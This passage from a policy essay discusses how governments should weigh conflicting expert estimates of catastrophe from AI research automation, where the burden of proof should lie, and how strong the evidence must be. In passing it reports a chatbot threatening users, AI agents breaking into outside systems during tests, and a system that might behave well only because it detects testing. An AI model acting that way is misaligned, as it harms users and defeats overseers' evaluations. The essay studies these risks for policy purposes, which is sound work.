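An official should therefore discount any reassurance that depends on AI progress being slow. The implications of these misses for the risk of catastrophe are less clear. LEAP's June 2026 medians for a catastrophe by 2050 are 5% with rapid progress and 1% with slow progress. If we assume for simplicity that those are the only two possibilities, a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 10% chance gets an overall risk of 1.4%. If past misses persuade that forecaster to raise the chance of rapid progress to 50%, the risk becomes 3%. The new estimate is about double the old one but still far below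 the worried group's 20%, because most of the gap comes from disagreement about what happens after AI becomes very capable.

The tournament's own data support this caution. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and estimates of long-term risk. The forecasters also did not underestimate technology in general, since they were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The misses weaken the case of sceptics who rely on the world changing slowly much more than the case of those who expect very capable AI soon but think people will manage to control it.

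One forecaster's success deserves more suspicion than the results of a whole panel. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 has held up surprisingly well. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that also proposes ways of pacing AI. But when many people publish predictions, a few will look good in hindsight by luck. Worried experts have also been badly wrong. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Williams doubts that superintelligence is imminent, but he finds none of the sceptical arguments conclusive and thinks that this should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

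### Combining the estimates

Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 20%. The plain average is about 10%. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1 to 999 for the first expert and 1 to 4 for the second. The square root of 1/999 × 1/4 is about 1/63, and odds of 1 to 63 are a probability of 1.6%. A government that would slow AI research whenever the risk exceeds 5% would therefore act if it used the plain average but not if it used the geometric mean.

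The plain average makes sense if one of the experts is right and the official has no idea which, so that the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. The geometric mean makes sense if both experts are looking at the same evidence and each has misjudged its strength by some factor, because such errors multiply. The AI dispute looks more like the first case, since the two camps start from different views of how the world works. That favours the plain average, though the weights need not be equal. An official who gives the sceptic nine times as much weight as the worried expert still gets 2.1%, about twenty times the sceptic's figure.

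The two methods are also sensitive to different people.

| First expert | Second expert | Plain average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 0.001% | 20% | 10% | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 40% | 20% | 2.5% |

A sceptic who moves from "very unlikely" to "almost impossible" barely changes the plain average but can cut the geometric mean by a factor of ten. If the sceptic says exactly zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the other experts estimate. The plain average depends mostly on the higher estimate, so an alarmist can drive it up by doubling theirs.

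Taking the median of many forecasts avoids both problems, and in the 2022 tournament it was considerably more accurate than the typical individual. It works badly when experts fall into two camps, because whoever picks the panel then decides the result. If eleven panellists say 0.1% and ten say 20%, the median is 0.1%. If one sceptic is replaced with a worried expert, the median becomes 20%.

Counting how many experts hold each view also assumes that they reached their views independently. In the 2023 study, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Ten people who trust the same colleagues and read the same papers may provide little more evidence than two or three.

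Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start with the same beliefs and know each other's current estimates. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* concludes from this that people should shift their views towards those of people who disagree with them, but acknowledges that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is problematic. The two groups in the Institute's study clearly started with different beliefs, so an official can't conclude from their continued disagreement that either side is being irrational.

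An official could also keep the experts' estimates separate instead of pooling them. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance, which a single probability hides. It describes a die with stars on at least one side and at most four. The chance of rolling a star is therefore between 1/6 and 4/6, and reporting both numbers shows how much is unknown. For AI, the official would keep both 0.1% and 20% and ask whether a measure's benefits outweigh its burdens at each. A light duty to report internal measurements might be justified at both, whereas a long halt might be justified only at 20%. The gap may matter less than it seems, since one of the sceptics in the 2023 study thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25% chance.

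### What the experts stand to gain

People who work for AI companies can profit from alarm, because a warning that the next model may be too powerful to control also advertises its power to investors, and costly safety rules can keep out smaller rivals. Companies and investors also profit from speed. Bengio writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that arguments for acceleration often come from very rich individuals and corporate lobbies that stand to profit in the short term, while everyone else bears the risk. He compares them to fossil fuel companies. Bengio also has a stake, since he is affiliated with LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI.

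Testimony from someone with a stake in the outcome is weaker evidence because they might have said the same thing anyway. Suppose an official initially puts the chance of danger at 10%. An independent expert would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 15% of the time if it were not, so that expert's warning should raise the estimate to 40%. A company employee might warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. The same warning from that employee should raise the estimate only to about 14%. The employee's stake is a good reason to raise the estimate less, but it isn't evidence that the warning is false. The same reasoning applies to an investor's reassurance.

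Testimony that goes against the speaker's interest deserves more weight, and courts make some allowance for this when deciding whether to admit hearsay. The employees who called for slowdown tools in July 2026 were asking for something that could slow their own employers. The signatories of their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Their request is hard to dismiss as advertising. But the statement also describes the competitive pressure that stops any company from slowing alone. A slowdown that applied to every company would relieve that pressure and might preserve the leaders' positions.

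Some staff at AI companies have estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported one such estimate after a colleague of the researcher resigned over similar concerns. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Resigning from a well-paid job is good evidence of sincerity, but a sincere person can still be wrong about a probability. Officials would learn more from asking company staff what they have seen inside the laboratory that outsiders have not.

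Agreement between people with different interests is also informative. The warning by Chan and colleagues has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as academic authors such as Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning at the University of Massachusetts. No single financial motive explains why they all signed it.

Officials should look at who paid for a survey and who chose the participants. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on AI risk, funded the 2023 study. Its staff and the wider effective altruism community referred the worried experts to the study. This makes the worried group a poor sample of AI experts generally, though it does not bias any individual's forecast.

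### When a government may rely on a minority

In *EC – Hormones* (1998), the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held that a responsible government may act in good faith on a scientific opinion that diverges from the majority view, if the opinion comes from qualified and respected sources. The United States and Canada had challenged the European Communities' ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones.

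The European side lost anyway, because its evidence was too general. It had studies showing that the hormones could cause cancer, but they did not examine residues in meat from treated cattle. One scientist estimated that such meat would give about one woman in a million breast cancer, but he had not based this on his own studies of the residues, and the Appellate Body refused to let it outweigh studies that had examined them. A famous researcher's 10% estimate of extinction has a similar weakness if nothing more specific supports it. METR's measurements of acceleration are much more specific, but they support the claim that progress is faster, not that it will end in catastrophe.

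The dispute returned in *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008), after the European side had commissioned new research. A WTO panel had weighed the competing scientific views for itself. The Appellate Body ruled that the panel should have asked only whether the science behind the ban came from a respected source and met the scientific community's standards of rigour, whether the reasoning was objective and coherent, and whether the results justified the ban. The science did not have to represent the majority view. The Appellate Body also objected to two of the panel's expert advisers because they had helped produce the international safety evaluations that the European side disputed. It never decided whether the ban was lawful.

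U.S. law gives federal agencies a similar freedom. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), opponents of a dam argued that new information about fish and muddy water required the Army Corps of Engineers to write another environmental study. The Corps's experts disagreed. The Supreme Court held unanimously that when experts disagree, an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified ones, even if a judge would find the other side more persuasive. The agency still has to examine the evidence and explain its decision.

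*Marsh* let a project continue, while the trade rulings concerned a government that wanted to stop something. Freedom to choose between experts can therefore protect a decision either to slow AI research or to leave it alone, but neither body of law obliges a government to act on a warning. The WTO rulings interpret an agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health, so they are only a model for AI. *Marsh* helps an agency only if Congress has given it power over AI research, and since *Loper Bright* (2024) courts have decided for themselves how far an agency's legal powers extend.

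### Waiting for consensus

A government could instead wait until the experts agree. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that policymakers should give great weight to scientific consensus, which he defines as general agreement among experts based on rigorous evidence built up over time. He finds that AI has no established process for reaching consensus and wants NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, to create one.

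A rule that requires scientific consensus places the burden of proof on one side, even if its drafters thought they were only asking for good science. If experts must agree that AI is dangerous before the government acts, a few stubborn sceptics can keep research going indefinitely. Under the opposite rule, such as the proposed ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, a few stubborn pessimists can block the work. Requiring consensus also gives companies a reason to fund dissent. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry funding, though he thinks it could manage the conflict of interest.

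Speed is another difficulty. Bommasani takes as a model the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which aims to publish a major assessment every five years. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, AI time horizons would double more than 16 times in five years.

The IPCC's way of reporting disagreement would still be useful. The IPCC looks for reasoned agreement and does not vote. Where its experts cannot agree, they use standard terms tied to numerical ranges of likelihood, and they can set out rival interpretations and attach dissenting comments. A government could ask a small panel to do the same for each claim in the AI warning within a few weeks, and to list every member's funding and shareholdings on the first page.

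## Deciding which side carries the burden

Some claims in the AI warning will stay unsettled however clearly a panel reports its disagreements, and the side with the burden of proof loses on those claims. Governments have argued about where to put that burden since the 1970s, when West Germany built its environmental policy on a forerunner of the precautionary principle. Most of the argument has been about chemicals, food and pollution, but much of it also applies to AI.

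### What the precautionary principle requires

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. The declaration covers only the environment. If the principle were applied to AI, an official could no longer refuse to act merely because experts disagree, but could still refuse because slowing down would cost too much or would not work.

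A group of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others went much further at a 1998 meeting in Wisconsin convened by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN). Their statement, given in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), called for precautionary measures against any activity that "raises threats of harm", without requiring that the harm be serious or the measures cost-effective. It also placed the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. The organisers complained that ordinary risk assessment gives new products the benefit of the doubt and leaves victims to prove what harmed them. Under the Wingspread rule, AI companies would have to prove that automated research is harmless, and they would lose if the evidence was inconclusive.

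The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) takes a position between these two. A government must first identify a possible harm and evaluate the science as fully as it can. Its measures should be proportionate to the level of protection it has chosen, treat like cases alike, and consider the advantages and disadvantages of both acting and not acting. They are provisional but have no fixed expiry date. They last as long as the science is inconclusive and the risk is too high for society to accept, and research into the risk has to continue in the meantime. Precaution can be as mild as funding a study or warning the public, and the Commission accepts that doing nothing is sometimes the right response.

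European law makes companies prove that drugs, pesticides and food additives are safe before selling them. For most other products, EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains that consumers have to demonstrate the danger. The Commission decides case by case whether to reverse that burden, and refused to make reversal a general rule. According to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2015), most experts agree that the precautionary principle does not in itself call for bans or a reversed burden.

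The law professor Richard Stewart sorted the many wordings of the precautionary principle into four versions. The table's last column adds an example of what each might mean for AI.

| Version | General rule | Possible rule for AI research automation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | Uncertainty does not rule out regulation | A regulator may act before the experts agree |
| Margin of safety | Keep the activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | Cap the number of research agents well below the number at which monitoring starts to fail |
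| Best available technology | Require the best safeguards unless the proponent shows there is no appreciable risk | Research continues, but under the best monitoring anyone has developed |
| Prohibitory | Ban the activity unless the proponent shows there is no appreciable risk | Research stops until the company proves it safe |

The last two versions both put the burden of proof on developers, but they differ in what the government does while the proof is missing: one lets the research continue and the other stops it. A reversed burden therefore doesn't have to mean a ban, though people who argue about it often assume it does.

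### Does the principle forbid everything?

The most influential critic is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues against the strong form, which calls for regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He considers the weak versions a truism, useful mainly against people who demand certainty before they will act, and he finds the Commission's text generally sensible.

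Sunstein calls this form of the precautionary principle "literally paralyzing" because there are risks on every side. Continuing AI research automation might lead to a loss of control. Slowing it might delay a cure for a deadly disease or let a careless rival take the lead. Working at half speed carries some of each risk. A rule against creating possible risks therefore forbids all three. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at one risk at a time. They focus on whatever danger comes easily to mind, ignore its probability, and feel a loss more keenly than a benefit they never received.

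Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, applied this argument to AI and concluded that the principle probably does not help. Officials who applied it would still have to compare an unknown benefit with an unknown harm.

The philosopher Daniel Steel has the best reply to Sunstein's criticism. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, he describes it as one half of a dilemma, in which the principle is either too weak to be interesting or too strong to be coherent. He rejects two easy ways out. Requiring some minimum of evidence before the principle applies doesn't help, because evidence that the precaution itself is harmful may meet that minimum too. A government also can't consider only the danger that prompted the precaution, just as a doctor who routinely gives antibiotics before surgery to prevent infection can't ignore the resistant bacteria that the practice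 might breed.

Steel instead defines "proportionality" precisely, as consistency and efficiency. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also count against it. Efficiency means that a government should prefer the less costly of the precautions that meet this requirement. He mentions the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A rule against anything that might cause mass deaths could seem to support a pre-emptive war, but the rule cannot justify the war, because the war might also cause mass deaths.

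A similar rule for AI would ban any activity that might cause a catastrophe, including AI research automation. But a ban in one country might let a less careful developer elsewhere get ahead and cause a catastrophe, so the rule would also forbid the ban and fails the consistency test. A better, narrower rule would require safeguards when there is scientific evidence that an activity could cause a catastrophe. This rule supports making companies monitor their research agents and report how fast their models are improving. Nobody has evidence that monitoring or reporting could cause a catastrophe, so the rule would not also require safeguards against them.

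A long halt could pass or fail the consistency test, depending on what rivals would do. If a rival is six months behind and would carry on, there is real evidence that a halt by the front-runner alone would put a less careful developer in the lead. If every leading country joined the halt and could check on the others, most of that evidence would disappear. The government therefore has to find out how rivals would respond before it can use the test to help decide whether to halt.

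The reply works for AI, but it depends on two choices that Steel's test does not settle. The first is how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe. About 60 million people die each year. If treatments would prevent 2% of those deaths, a halt that delayed the treatments by a year would lead to 1.2 million deaths. The halt would fail the test if a million deaths counted as a catastrophe, but pass if only threats to humanity's survival did. The second choice is how much protection to aim for. Reporting always costs less than a halt, so it would always be the more efficient choice, but reporting alone stops nothing. Comparing costs makes sense only between measures that protect people equally well, so a government should follow the Commission and choose its level of protection first.

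### The case for a burden on those who would restrict AI

ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, defends what it calls the innovation principle. In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), it argues that most innovations benefit society and pose only modest risks, so government should clear the way for them and add guardrails where necessary. ITIF holds that speculative fears should not delay concrete benefits, and that precaution makes AI slower to develop, more expensive and worse.

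Most new technologies have been worth having, but we can't infer much from that about the rare technology that could do irreversible harm. A clean record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew safely nine times before it broke apart in 1986. A shuttle with a 28% chance of disaster on each flight would still have had about a 5% chance of surviving nine in a row, so nine safe flights could not rule out a risk that high. A few years of AI research automation without a catastrophe are similarly weak evidence of safety, especially as the systems keep changing.

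The transhumanist philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle as a rival to precaution. It starts from people's freedom to innovate, so anyone who wants a restriction has to justify it and count the opportunities it would destroy as well as its direct costs. Restrictions should also be proportionate to the probability and size of the impact. If there were a 5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity, a severe restriction could be proportionate even under this presumption of freedom.

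Developers also object that nobody can prove a negative. Hathcock (2000) complains in *The Precautionary Principle* that attempts to apply the principle to new foods have led to an impossible demand for proof of safety. (He worked for the Council for Responsible Nutrition, a trade association of supplement makers.) The problem is worse for AI. No number of passed tests can show that a system will never escape control, and a capable system might behave well because it detects it is being tested.

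This is a strong objection to requiring proof of zero risk, but a burden of proof need not demand that. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, points out that the law could require an activity's proponent to show that its benefits outweigh its costs. Even Sunstein acknowledges that everything depends on what the side with the burden has to show. How much it should have to show is a question about the standard of proof.

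People who warn about AI can also face an impossible burden of proof. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi has called it baseless to predict that AI will probably surpass people by 2030 through recursive self-improvement, partly because nobody can say exactly which operations a machine would have to perform to build something smarter than people. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that anyone who could describe a future invention in that much detail would already be well on the way to building it, so the same reasoning would dismiss every forecast of a new technology. A government that required that much detail about the danger before acting could never act in time.

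A more practical worry is that requiring proof of safety could entrench large firms, because much of the cost is fixed. A cost of $20 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 20% for one with $100 million. Established producers also use precaution against competitors. Sunstein cites European farmers who invoked it against American rivals that relied more on genetically modified crops.

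A government can exempt small firms by applying the burden only above a certain level of spending or computing power. Above that level, the burden should fall on any company that automates research, including with models it already has. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required a review of new chemicals but let companies keep selling about 60,000 existing ones without testing them, which favoured old products even where the new ones were safer. An AI rule that applied only to future models would similarly favour whichever companies were ahead when it took effect.

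### Evidence-based policy and the evidence dilemma

California's SB 1047 set off the most prominent American argument over how much evidence AI regulation needs. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, maintain the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The state would still have had to prove a violation in court, so the bill divided the burden between developers and the state rather than reversing it.

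Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how they were used. He wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI was heading. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had urged him to reject the bill, writing that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

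Seventeen academics, with Rishi Bommasani as first author, put the argument more carefully the same year. They wanted the risks to meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopted any "highly committal" policy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), arguing that estimates of the risk from highly advanced AI are meaningless because there are no past data to check them against. But if nobody can estimate the chance of a disaster, nobody can say that it is low either, and the government still has to choose.

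Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that requiring strong evidence before regulating can prevent people from gathering it. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They concede that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think that the less anyone knows, the stronger the case for process regulation that makes developers investigate and report what they find.

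Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures. Developers would register their most advanced models, report their computing use and serious incidents, and commission independent risk assessments. Courts could compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. In February 2025 the European Union had nine of these measures fully in place and the United States had one. California moved in this direction in September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, where research automation happens.

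The academics' position is closer to this than it looks, because they applied the high standard only to highly committal policies and also favoured registration and incident reporting. But they gave regulators no definite role in either. The remaining dispute is whether the law should compel companies to produce evidence now.

The case for compelling companies to produce evidence is that the existing evidence is biased. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents could lose them a lawsuit. So when the burden of proof rests entirely on outsiders, a company has some reason not to look for problems. Casper and colleagues also found that five of the seventeen academics had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might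 affect.

They also draw a parallel with tobacco, where the industry called for more research to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later described the demand for scientific proof as "a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison justifies suspicion when a company asks for more proof, but it is weak evidence about AI. The case against smoking was already strong in the 1960s, whereas the evidence for an AI catastrophe is still thin. People with no stake in the industry can also reasonably ask for better evidence before a government stops research.

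The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Its second edition, published in February 2026, states that AI capabilities advance quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm.

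Process regulation eases the dilemma because a mistaken reporting rule does little harm and is easy to repeal. But the dilemma remains, because a report prevents harm only if someone can act on it in time. In an intelligence explosion that produced a year's worth of progress every month, a government that received quarterly reports could be three years of progress behind. The faster AI might accelerate, the more important it is that a government already has the power to intervene when an alarming report arrives.

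### The case for a burden on developers

Sachs argues that whoever creates a risk should carry the burden of proof, because this makes companies study their products before anyone gets hurt, and because people who expose others to a hazard for their own benefit owe them a justification. He does not want the rule to govern every risk, and he thinks it is most useful where nobody knows how likely or how serious the harm might be, or where the harm would fall unfairly on some people.

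Both reasons apply to AI research automation, but the practical one is stronger. The companies hold the models, the logs and most of the computing power, so only they can produce much of the evidence that either side needs. The moral reason doesn't settle the matter on its own. Many of the people at risk have no say over the laboratories, but patients waiting for a cure didn't choose the risks of slowing either.

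#### Drugs

American drug law moved the burden of proof onto companies in stages. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but a company could start selling after 60 days if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not objected. After thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects abroad, Congress changed the default in 1962. Companies now have to wait for approval and show that the drug is both safe and effective.

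Earlier in a drug's development, the burden is divided. A company must submit its evidence to the FDA before testing a drug on people, but it may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. This is a useful model for AI because the dangerous step may come long before a product goes on sale. A research system could spend months improving its successors inside a laboratory without any customer using it. A safety check at release would then come too late, so the burden would have to apply before the company put the system to work.

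The comparison with drug trials has limits. A drug trial that goes wrong usually harms only the volunteers, but an AI research system might cause harm far outside the laboratory. The drug also stays the same between the trial and the pharmacy, while an AI research system's successor could be quite different from the one the regulator examined.

#### Chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act put the burden of proof on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it. The agency also needed evidence that a chemical might be dangerous before it could order a company to run tests, and it often lacked that evidence because nobody had run the tests. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban, on which the agency had worked for ten years. By 2016, when Congress strengthened the law, the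 EPA had restricted only five of the chemicals that were on the market when the law took effect. Sachs blames the burden of proof for crippling the system.

The European Union chose the opposite default in 2006, under the slogan "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports more than a tonne of a chemical a year must register information about its hazards or stop selling it. Companies have since registered more than 20,000 chemicals, although many of the registrations have lacked required data.

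The European rule is mostly a burden of production, the duty to bring evidence. For most substances, the authorities still carry the burden of persuasion and must show that the risk is unacceptable before restricting a chemical. The European Union has obtained much information this way without making every company prove its products safe. Under a similar "no data, no automation" rule for AI, a laboratory that wanted AI to do more of its research would first have to hand over measurements of how fast its models were improving and how often its monitors caught misbehaviour.

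#### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists asked their own field to accept the full burden of proof for creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. No one has made such bacteria, but immune systems might fail to recognise them, and they could spread without natural predators. The scientists proposed in *Science* that nobody create them unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of the group had previously worked towards creating mirror life.

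The burden of proof was easy to accept for mirror bacteria because they were probably at least a decade away, their benefits were modest, and no company depended on making them. AI research automation, by contrast, is already under way and earns its developers a lot of money. But the scientists also kept their restriction narrow, ruling out only the bacteria themselves and leaving room for research on individual mirror-image molecules, which could be useful in medicine. A government could do the same with AI by letting it assist researchers and putting the full burden of proof on anyone who wants to run the whole research loop without people.

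#### Superintelligence

The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed, applies the prohibitory version of the principle to AI. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. The statement does not specify who would decide whether consensus exists. The proposed ban also targets an outcome, and a laboratory may not know in advance which training run will produce superintelligence. A rule about how a company does its research is easier to check.

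In September 2026 OpenAI took a narrower position on the research itself, saying that fully autonomous self-improvement should wait until it can be done safely. A leading developer thus accepts that uncertainty is a reason to hold back from this step. But OpenAI would still judge its own evidence, and its position depends heavily on the word "fully". A project in which people did only 5% of the work could run up to twenty times as fast as one that people did alone, and OpenAI could still truthfully say that the research was not fully autonomous.

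### A sceptic can still favour precaution

Williams shows why all this should matter to sceptics of an intelligence explosion too. He starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The prediction that history's largest and fastest transformation will happen within a few years is such a claim, so he thinks it reasonable to begin by doubting it. When the question is what to believe, he therefore puts the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion.

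Deciding whether to act is separate from judging what is likely, as it was for the handyman who wanted proof that the ladder was sound. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that ends in catastrophe at 3%. The sceptic can reasonably believe that it probably won't happen, but 3% is far too high to ignore when most of humanity could die. Sceptics who ask the government to do nothing therefore need a further argument, for example that every available measure would make matters worse.

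Williams adds that the best sceptical arguments dispute the speed and scale of the change but not its direction. This affects which precautions make sense. If self-improvement will take fifteen years, an emergency halt now would be premature, while a duty to report progress would build the record that a later government will need.

Even the strong form of the precautionary principle, as Sunstein defines it, requires some scientific plausibility, so nobody can demand action just by inventing a terrible story. The European Commission also expects a scientific evaluation before a government invokes the principle, though it allows governments to act on the view of a credible minority. The AI warning meets the plausibility requirement because METR has measured a speed-up, and AI agents have broken into outside computer systems during tests.

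### Would it be better to state prior probabilities?

Some critics would drop talk of burdens altogether. They argue that saying "the burden of proof is on you" ends a discussion by excusing one side from making a case, and that it hides an assumption about what AI resembles. Someone who sees AI as one more new technology will want proof of danger, while someone who sees it as an approaching meteor will want proof of safety. These critics would have both people state and justify their prior probabilities, meaning how likely they thought a catastrophe was before looking at the specific evidence.

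Officials who disagree about whether AI is dangerous would do better to debate their priors than who bears the burden of proof, because priors can decide the result. Evidence that is ten times as likely to appear if AI is dangerous as if it is safe would raise a prior of 1% to about 9%, and a prior of 20% to about 71%. Two officials could therefore agree about the evidence and still reach opposite conclusions. A single official with settled probabilities and a settled view of the downsides would not need a burden of proof.

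A government's advisers usually have different priors, and stating them does not remove the difference. Each adviser can reply that their own prior is as good as anyone else's, and the government still has to decide what to do.

Requiring companies to prove safety can also give the regulator information beyond its prior. Suppose 100 companies each know privately whether their systems would pass a demanding safety test, and 30 of them would fail. If the regulator has to prove danger, all 100 can keep quiet, and the regulator knows only its prior, a 30% chance that any given system would fail. If each company has to show a pass, 70 will publish their results, and the regulator can infer that the other 30 would fail. This assumes that the test measures something important and that companies cannot fake a pass, so independent testers should run it.

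### Dividing the burden

Most disputes about the burden treat it as a single choice for the whole of AI. The examples from drugs, chemicals and mirror bacteria suggest setting it separately for each measure, according to how much harm the measure itself could do. Sunstein suggests something similar for the weak version of the principle: weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence controls. One way to divide the burden for AI research automation would be this:

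| Question | Who has to show what | Result if the evidence doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Must companies report on their automated research? | The government shows a plausible route to serious harm | Companies report |
| May a company give AI more of its research while people approve the important steps? | The company shows that its monitoring works | People keep doing that part of the work |
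| May a company run the loop without people? | The company shows that it can keep control | The loop does not start |
| Should all frontier research halt for a long period? | Those who want the halt show that the danger is serious and that a halt would reduce it | Research continues under the other rules |

The burden changes sides in the last row because a long halt could itself do great harm. It might give the lead to a careless rival or cause deaths by delaying medicine, so Steel's consistency test requires the halt's supporters to show that it would not. Neither reporting nor waiting a little longer before removing people from the loop carries a comparable danger.

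Companies might exploit this division by withholding the evidence that supporters of a halt would need. When a party to a lawsuit destroys or hides evidence, the court may infer that the evidence would have hurt that party's case. A government could likewise treat a missing or heavily redacted report as a reason for stronger measures, provided the company had the option of showing the redacted parts to a trusted inspector. Without such a rule, a company that kept its data secret would be better off than one that disclosed an alarming result.

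## Setting how strong the proof must be

After placing the burden of proof, a government still has to decide how much evidence is enough. That depends mostly on how bad it would be to slow safe research compared with failing to slow dangerous research.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that carrying on would be dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed danger. Slowing AI research is a mistake only if carrying on would have been safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Letting research continue is a mistake only if the danger is real, so its expected cost is p × M. The government should slow research when

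p × M > (1 − p) × F

Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + M) > F, and dividing by F + M gives the threshold:

p > F / (F + M)

| How bad a missed danger is, compared with a false alarm | Slow when the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 10 times as bad | 9.1% |
| 100 times as bad | 1.0% |
| 1,000 times as bad | 0.1% |

"More likely than not" is the right standard only when acting wrongly and failing to act are equally bad mistakes. An official who refuses to slow AI research until danger is more likely than not is treating a needless delay as equal to a catastrophe, probably without meaning to. The same reasoning explains why criminal trials set a high standard, since convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* calculates that if it is nine times as bad, a jury should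 convict only when the probability of guilt is above 90%. The standard for slowing AI research may need to be lower than "more likely than not", because the worse mistake there may be failing to act.

Doctors can use the same formula to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, though they have not used it widely. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's original version, which compares the net benefit of treating someone who is ill with the net harm of treating someone who is not. For AI, M should likewise include only the net benefit of slowing. Suppose a delay does 1 unit of harm and a catastrophe does 100. If slowing always prevents the catastrophe, M is 99 (the catastrophe minus the delay) and the threshold is 1%. If slowing works only one time in ten, because rivals usually carry on, it prevents 10 units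 of harm on average, so M falls to 9 and the threshold rises to 10%. Two officials who agree about the danger and the stakes can therefore still disagree about slowing if they differ on how likely it is to work.

Each measure also needs its own threshold. Suppose a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm. A reporting duty that does 1 unit of harm and prevents one catastrophe in 20 is worth having if the probability of a catastrophe without any measure is above 0.2%. A halt that does 500 units of harm and prevents half of all catastrophes is worth having only if that probability is above 10%.

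When the evidence leaves a range of probabilities, the burden of proof still matters. Suppose the threshold for slowing research is a 1% probability of harm, and credible estimates run from 0.1% to 20%. Whichever side has the burden of proof loses, because a company trying to prove safety can't rule out the 20% estimate, and those trying to prove danger can't rule out the 0.1% estimate.

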